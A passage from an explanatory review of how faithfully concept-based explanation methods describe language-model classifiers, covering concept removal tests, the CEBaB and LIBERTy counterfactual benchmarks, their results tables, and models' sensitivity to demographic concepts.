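| RoBERTa, toxicity | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, news | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama 2, toxicity | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5, news | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5, toxicity | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

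VQLC had the largest effect in seven settings and k-means in five. Hierarchical clustering was never first, but it was usually close. The average effect over all settings was 0.339 for VQLC, 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for k-means. About two thirds of the gap between VQLC and k-means came from BERT on news. The effect depended far more on the model than on the algorithm. VQLC's clearest advantage was on Llama 2, where all the effects were small.

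Yu and colleagues also had three language models rank the concepts by how well they explained each prediction. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. K-means ranked best for Llama 2 on news, with an average rank of 1.19 compared with 1.91 and 2.08 for the others, yet removing its concepts had the smallest effect on the model in that setting. This single case is doubtful because the three models' rankings agreed less there than in any other setting, but it is consistent with the idea that concepts can be convincing without having much effect on the model.

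### Projection instead of subtraction

Garg and colleagues' cross-layer method also uses a codebook, but it groups vectors from one layer by how well they help predict the vectors of a later layer. For BERT and RoBERTa, the two layers are 8 and 12. The method aims to find concepts that the later layers use, but the predicting network also receives the ungrouped vectors, so it doesn't depend on the concepts alone.

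Garg and colleagues improve on LACOAT's removal test, which subtracted a cluster's whole average from the model's vector. They use projection, which removes only the part of the vector h that lies along the concept vector c. But that part may be nearly all of h. If h is (9, 2) and c is (8, 2), subtraction leaves (1, 0), while projection leaves about (0.06, −0.24), which is even less. The two vectors are similar mostly because both have a large first coordinate, which all the vectors in a layer might share. Projection is more selective only if c represents what distinguishes the cluster from the others, for example after the average of all the clusters is subtracted from it.

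The researchers removed the concept that matched the most important word in each text. They then classified the altered vector with a probe, a small separate network trained on unaltered vectors. For comparison, they removed a random direction or one of the method's other concepts. The table shows the probe's accuracy.

| Model and data | Unaltered | Random direction | Another concept | Matching concept |
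|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| BERT, toxicity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 86.1% | 73.7% |
| BERT, news | 74.6% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5, toxicity | 83.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
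| Qwen2.5, news | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

In eight of the nine settings, removing the matching concept hurt performance more than removing another concept. This is better evidence than a comparison with random directions, whose removal had almost no effect in most settings. Comparing only with random directions can make a method look better than it is. On news, removing an unrelated concept from RoBERTa lowered its score by 44 points, compared with 4 for a random direction. The test could have been stricter, because the program tended to choose concepts far from the matching one, and removing a nearby concept might have hurt performance more.

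The cross-layer method caused the largest fall in accuracy in 5 of 12 settings, more often than any of the four competing methods. It did better than LACOAT's hierarchical clusters in 8 of the 12. The size of the fall varied widely. The headline "up to 93%" is the relative fall for RoBERTa on film reviews, while the fall for Llama 2 on news was 1.6%.

In one study, 14 people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and guessed which label the model had given. They were right 78 per cent of the time with clouds from the cross-layer method and 54 per cent with hierarchical clusters. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. The model had mislabelled about half of the reviews, so a cloud that reflected a review's true sentiment would have misled participants about as often as it helped. Even so, they agreed with each other moderately well about the hierarchical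 clusters (a kappa of 0.59) and rated their confidence at 6 out of 10, so people can evidently agree on what a cluster suggests while learning very little about the model from it.

### When removal produces something unnatural

RoBERTa's 5.9 per cent accuracy on film reviews is suspiciously low. With only two labels, a probe with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. Accuracy this far below half means that removal reversed the sentiment instead of erasing it.

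Removing a concept by projection can flip a review's apparent sentiment when the concept vector expresses that sentiment more strongly than the review does. Suppose the second coordinate is positive for praise and negative for criticism. A mildly positive review has the vector (10, 1), and its concept has the vector (10, 2). Projection leaves about (0.19, −0.96), which the probe would classify as criticism. The first coordinate has also fallen from 10 to almost 0, a value that may not occur in any real review. The probe wasn't trained on such vectors, so its output may show little about how a model treats real text.

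Deleting words has a similar problem, because a classifier trained on complete reviews may react to the oddness of a fragment like "acting, plot".

Several controls help to separate the effect of a concept from the effect of damage:

- **Remove something else of the same size.** Removing a random direction hardly changes a vector, so a fair control is one that changes it about as much as removing the concept does. For text, it deletes the same number of words of the same kind, such as adjectives without sentiment.
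- **Remove a related concept.** If removing insults about appearance has the same effect as removing insults about intelligence, the evidence supports only a broader concept, such as insults.
- **Replace instead of removing.** An analyst can set a vector's position along a direction to its average over many texts, or to its value in another real text, so that this position stays within the normal range. In a sentence, "awful plot" can become "ordinary plot". The combination may still be unusual, but less so than a gap.
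- **Train a new probe on the altered vectors.** If it can still recover the sentiment, the removal only moved the information to a place where the old probe couldn't use it.
- **Check the model's own output.** A probe can use information that the model ignores, so its errors don't establish that the model's predictions depend on the concept.

Replacement tests don't settle every dispute, because researchers disagree about which results count as misleading. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argue that methods such as distributed alignment search, which swap part of one text's vector for another's, can create an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues respond that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found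 in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

Changing the text by hand avoids many of these problems. A person can rewrite "excellent acting, awful plot" as "excellent acting, clever plot", which is still a normal review. The classifier then computes all its vectors in the usual way, and the change in its output can be a standard for judging an explanation.

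## How close do concept explanations come to measured effects?

An explanation that gives bad service as the reason for a review's negative label implies that the classifier's output would have been more favourable if the service had been good. Researchers can test this by editing the review to describe good service, measuring how the output changes, and comparing that change with the one the explanation method predicted from the original review.

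### Measuring the effect of one concept

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) was the first large benchmark for this test. One of its pairs of texts describes a Sunday jazz brunch. The first version includes "The service was great, my server answered all of my questions." The second replaces this with "The only bad spot was the horrid service" and keeps the same praise for the food and music. Five people rated each version, and the most common rating fell from five stars to four. The second text is a counterfactual of the first because one concept has changed and the rest is much the same.

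Suppose a classifier gives the two versions these probabilities:

| Version | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Bad service | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Difference | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.40 |

The last row is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities for the original text and f(x′) the list for the counterfactual. Ideally, x′ would be the review the same diner would have written after the same brunch with worse service. Nobody can observe that review, so an edited one takes its place. Averaging the ICaCE over many pairs gives the causal concept effect, which describes the classifier's general behaviour.

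An explanation method receives only the original text and, in some cases, a description of the change. Its error is the average distance between the effects it predicts and the measured ones:

error = average of distance(ICaCE, predicted effect) over all pairs

Abraham and colleagues used three distances. The straight-line distance takes account of both the direction and the size of an effect. The cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, compares only the directions, and the third distance compares only the sizes. For the brunch review, three possible predictions would have these errors:

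| Predicted effect | Straight-line | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.10, −0.20) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| (−0.20, −0.20, 0.40) | 0.98 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.30, 0.10, −0.40) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first prediction has the right direction but is half the right size. The second has the right size, but it implies that bad service makes a positive label more likely.

### CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. They paid people to rewrite each one so that its opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, became negative or disappeared. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled the opinions in each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

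The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to predict the star ratings. The table shows how many stars a change from bad to good added on average.

| Concept | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the concepts in the same order as people did but responded to service almost one and a half times as strongly, by 1.42 stars compared with 0.98. A faithful explanation of BERT has to predict 1.42 stars, even though 0.98 describes diners better.

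The benchmark compared six published methods with a simple baseline called Approx. To predict the effect of bad service on a review, Approx looks for another real review with bad service and the same opinions on food, ambiance and noise, and runs the classifier on it. The six methods were:

- **CONEXP**, which subtracts the average output for all reviews with good service from the average for all reviews with bad service.
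- **S-Learner**, which trains a simple model to predict the classifier's output from the four concept labels, then switches one label.
- **TCAV**, adapted to give the sensitivity of each label to a concept activation vector.
- **ConceptSHAP**, which measures how much each concept adds to every combination of the other concepts.
- **INLP**, the repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues used to remove grammatical information from BERT.
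- **CausaLM**, which trains a second language model to lose the information about a concept, and compares the outputs.

The table shows their errors for BERT with five star ratings. "Random" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Straight-line | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
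| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Only S-Learner and INLP matched Approx, or beat it by more than a trivial amount, on direction or straight-line distance. No method came close to Approx on size. TCAV predicted the direction of an effect no better than chance.

TCAV was at a disadvantage, however, because it lacked information that Approx, S-Learner and CONEXP had about whether the service was going from good to bad or from bad to good. Abraham and colleagues also built TCAV's concept vector for service by separating reviews that mention service from reviews that don't, so praise and criticism were on the same side. Like a cluster that contains both "good" and "bad", such a vector can hardly predict which way the rating will move. The result is a fair criticism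 of this version of TCAV, but we can infer little from it about a vector built from praise of service alone.

The straight-line distance can also mislead, because a method can score better by predicting almost no effect. For an LSTM classifier, CausaLM had a straight-line error of 0.76, a size error of 0.76 and a cosine distance of 1.00, which is the combination a method gets when its predicted effects are close to zero. Approx predicted the direction better than chance, but its straight-line error was higher, at 0.86.

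### Learning from counterfactuals

None of these methods had used counterfactual texts for training. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a copy of the classifier on pairs of original and edited reviews. In the simpler of their two versions, the copy receives the original review plus a marker that means, for example, "service becomes negative". Training adjusts the copy until its output matches the original classifier's output for the edited review. The trained copy can then predict the effect of a change without an edited text.

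For BERT, this method lowered the cosine distance from 0.59 with the best earlier method to 0.35, and the straight-line error from 0.74 to 0.45. When the pairs were different real reviews with suitable labels instead of human edits, the cosine distance was 0.46 and the straight-line error was 0.63. The method needs many such pairs and a new copy for every classifier, and the copy is itself a neural network that nobody can read.

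Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, had ChatGPT rewrite the review and ran the classifier on the result. They also tried to improve matching, the approach behind Approx, which looks for a suitable text in an existing collection. They trained an encoder to place a review close to its generated counterfactuals and to reviews with the right combination of opinions, and further from unsuitable ones.

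The errors reported here are averages of the three distances over five models. With a single counterfactual per review, ChatGPT's error was 0.30 when the prompt included examples, compared with 0.52 for the trained matching method, 0.58 for Approx and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review with the right service label. Using ten matches instead of one lowered trained matching's error to 0.46. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating text, but it was clearly less accurate on CEBaB.

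### LIBERTy

ChatGPT's success on CEBaB may partly reflect how people made the benchmark. Someone asked to change what a short review says about the service usually replaces a few words, and so does ChatGPT. In *LIBERTy* (January 2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues argue that CEBaB therefore rewards methods for imitating human editors. They generate the texts in their own benchmark from a structural causal model, a set of formulas that determine each concept from its causes and random noise.

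One of its three datasets consists of invented conversations in which someone from human resources asks a working nurse about their background and job. A nurse's department depends on gender and race:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

The program rounds the result to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. If the noise is 0.8, an African American man gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To create the counterfactual, the program changes the gender, keeps the noise at 0.8 and applies the formula again. The result is 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the woman works in intensive care.

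GPT-4o then writes both interviews from the lists of concepts. For both versions, it receives the same template for the text's structure and the same persona with a few personal details. The researchers set GPT-4o to give the same text whenever it gets the same instructions, so the two interviews can't differ because of chance in the writing. They call the results "silver" counterfactuals because they follow exactly from the causal model but the texts are synthetic.

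| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | personal statement | one of three levels of quality | 998 |

The texts average over 300 words, and each causal model has at least eight variables. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen2.5 model on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training.

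### Getting the order right

Some explanation methods produce scores on their own scale, so comparing those scores directly with changes in probability would be unfair. Gat and colleagues had proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness, under which a change that a method ranks above another should also have a larger true effect. Toker and colleagues turned this into a score by checking, for each label, whether the method correctly predicts which of two changes to the same text raises that label's probability more.

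Suppose bad service changes the probabilities of the negative, neutral and positive labels for the brunch review by (0.20, 0.20, −0.40), and a noisy room changes them by (0.10, 0.05, −0.15). The differences between the two effects are 0.10, 0.15 and −0.25. If a method gives (4, 1, −5) for service and (1, 2, −3) for noise, its differences are 3, −1 and −2. The signs agree for the negative and positive labels but not for the neutral one, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

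Random signs would score about 0.5. Some methods scored far lower, probably because many of their predicted differences were exactly zero, and a predicted tie counts as a mistake unless the true effects are also tied. For example, generated counterfactuals scored 0.10 with Llama on the disease data.

The table shows the average results for single texts. The error is again the mean of the three distances.

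| Method | Source of the prediction | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | texts with similar vectors in an encoder trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | texts with similar probabilities for the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | texts with the same predicted values for the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | texts with similar vectors in a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
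| Pretrained matching | texts with similar vectors in DeBERTa before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | a rewritten text by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | removal of the concept from the model's vectors | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's figures cover only the disease data and the three fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.29 on the same data and models, so a harder test does not explain LEACE's low ranking.

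Even the best method, fine-tuned matching, got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and its lead depends on which model is being explained. Its encoder was a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the DeBERTa classifier in the test, and the method's error for that classifier was only 0.16. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for ConVecs. For Llama, it had no advantage over the two general encoders on the nurse and CV data. Fine-tuned matching therefore seems to work best when its encoder resembles the model being explained.

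Toker and colleagues also ranked whole concepts by their average effect on each model. Fine-tuned matching ordered 78 to 88 per cent of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. ConceptSHAP, which they tested only on the fine-tuned models, ordered 33 to 45 per cent correctly, worse than a random order. For the Qwen model on the nurse data, the three most important concepts were gender, department and age. Fine-tuned matching had seniority in its top three instead of department, although department had almost the same effect as gender.

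### Why the ranking reversed

Generated counterfactuals were the best method on CEBaB but close to the worst on LIBERTy. Matching with a fine-tuned encoder ranked higher on LIBERTy than on CEBaB. In Gat and colleagues' experiment, it did no better than a random match when it used one text per review.

The two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's editors tried to hold everything else constant. In LIBERTy, changing a nurse's gender can also change the department, and the measured effect includes both. Gemini's instructions named the concepts that might change as a result, but not the formulas, so Gemini could not work out that this particular nurse should move from psychiatry to intensive care. Matching has an advantage because the texts it chooses from follow the same formulas.

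Poor prompting is an unlikely explanation. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data and kept the one that distinguished causes of the changed concept from its consequences. They call it the best of the four, but they report an average error of 0.57 for it, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that just listed all the concepts. Using the lower-error prompt would hardly have changed the ranking.

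Generated counterfactuals may therefore still be good at predicting the effect of changing a few words, but they did poorly at predicting the total effect of a change when only the formulas determine its consequences.

### How sensitive are the models to race, gender and age?

The counterfactuals also show how strongly each model responds to a concept, independently of any explanation. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in probability over all labels, so the maximum is 2. The last row shows the effect on the correct label in the causal model.

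| Model | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age | Nurses: department | CVs: race | CVs: gender | CVs: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
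| Causal model | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues report that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that companies trained them to be. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the test, and on the nurse data it was the most sensitive of the five models to race. Llama, whose weights are public, was less sensitive than GPT-4o to all three demographic concepts in that data, but it also hardly responded to department.

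A simpler explanation for the difference is that the other three models learned from labels that depend on race, gender and age, while GPT-4o and Llama had no access to those labels. The companies' training may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

GPT-4o's high figure for race is not clear evidence of racial bias either, because changing a nurse's race can also change the department, and GPT-4o responded strongly to department. Isolating the response to race would require changing the race while keeping the department the same.

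### Does only the intended concept change?

The accuracy of the measured effects depends on the pairs of texts used to measure them. One pair in CEBaB changes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The dataset labels this edit as removing a negative opinion of the ambiance, but it reverses the opinion of the whole visit, and the rating rises from one star to five. Removing criticism of the ambiance raised ratings by an average of 0.91 stars, so a method that predicted a typical effect would have a large error on this pair.

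Different editors can also change the same review in different ways. CEBaB has 176 pairs of edits that start from the same review and have the same goal, and the ratings in most pairs differ by at most one star. A one-star difference is small compared with the effect of changing food, which moves the rating by almost two stars, but large compared with the effect of changing noise.

LIBERTy avoids differences between editors, but GPT-4o regenerates the whole text for each counterfactual. In one published pair, the interviewer greets a male nurse as "James", while the female nurse in the counterfactual has no name. Fixed instructions make such differences repeatable but don't prevent them, so the measured effect of gender may include the effect of a missing name.

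Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They found 98 per cent of the intended concept values in the interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 85 per cent in the CVs. If a CV never mentions the applicant's age, changing the age may barely alter the text, and the measured effect will be too small. The annotators rated the pairs of texts 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could be the same person's text with one concept changed.

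Toker and colleagues point out that their causal models don't have to be realistic, because the benchmark measures effects on the classifier, not on real nurses or applicants. This is a good defence of the measurements, but it doesn't guarantee that the same methods would do best on text written by people. The reversal between the two benchmarks is a reason to doubt that they would.

### Discovered clusters remain untested

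None of the methods in these tables used word clusters found by an algorithm. ConceptSHAP came closest, since its original version finds its own concepts, but both benchmarks replaced those with vectors for human-labelled concepts. Toker and colleagues cite LACOAT and the latent concepts of Dalvi and colleagues as related work but test neither. The poor results for TCAV and ConceptSHAP are therefore not evidence against clusters, nor do the good results for matching directly support them.

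Matching provides some indirect support because, like clustering, it relies on closeness between vectors. On LIBERTy, texts that were close together in a fine-tuned encoder helped predict how a classifier would respond to a change. But matching considered only texts that already had the desired value of the named concept, so closeness alone did not identify the concept.

To test a discovered cluster on CEBaB, a researcher would first have to match it to one of the four concepts. A cluster of "waiter", "server", "staff" and "hostess" concerns service, but it is neither positive nor negative, so it can't predict whether a change will raise or lower the rating. A cluster of "rude", "slow" and "inattentive" is negative but misses complaints like "we waited 45 minutes for our pasta". A large error could then mean either that the classifier doesn't use the cluster or that the cluster is a poor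 match for "service".

Many clusters, such as BERT's cluster of decimal numbers, have no counterpart among the benchmark's concepts. For these, someone would have to write new pairs of texts that differ only in the cluster's theme. This is possible only if the theme is clear enough for an editor to change it.
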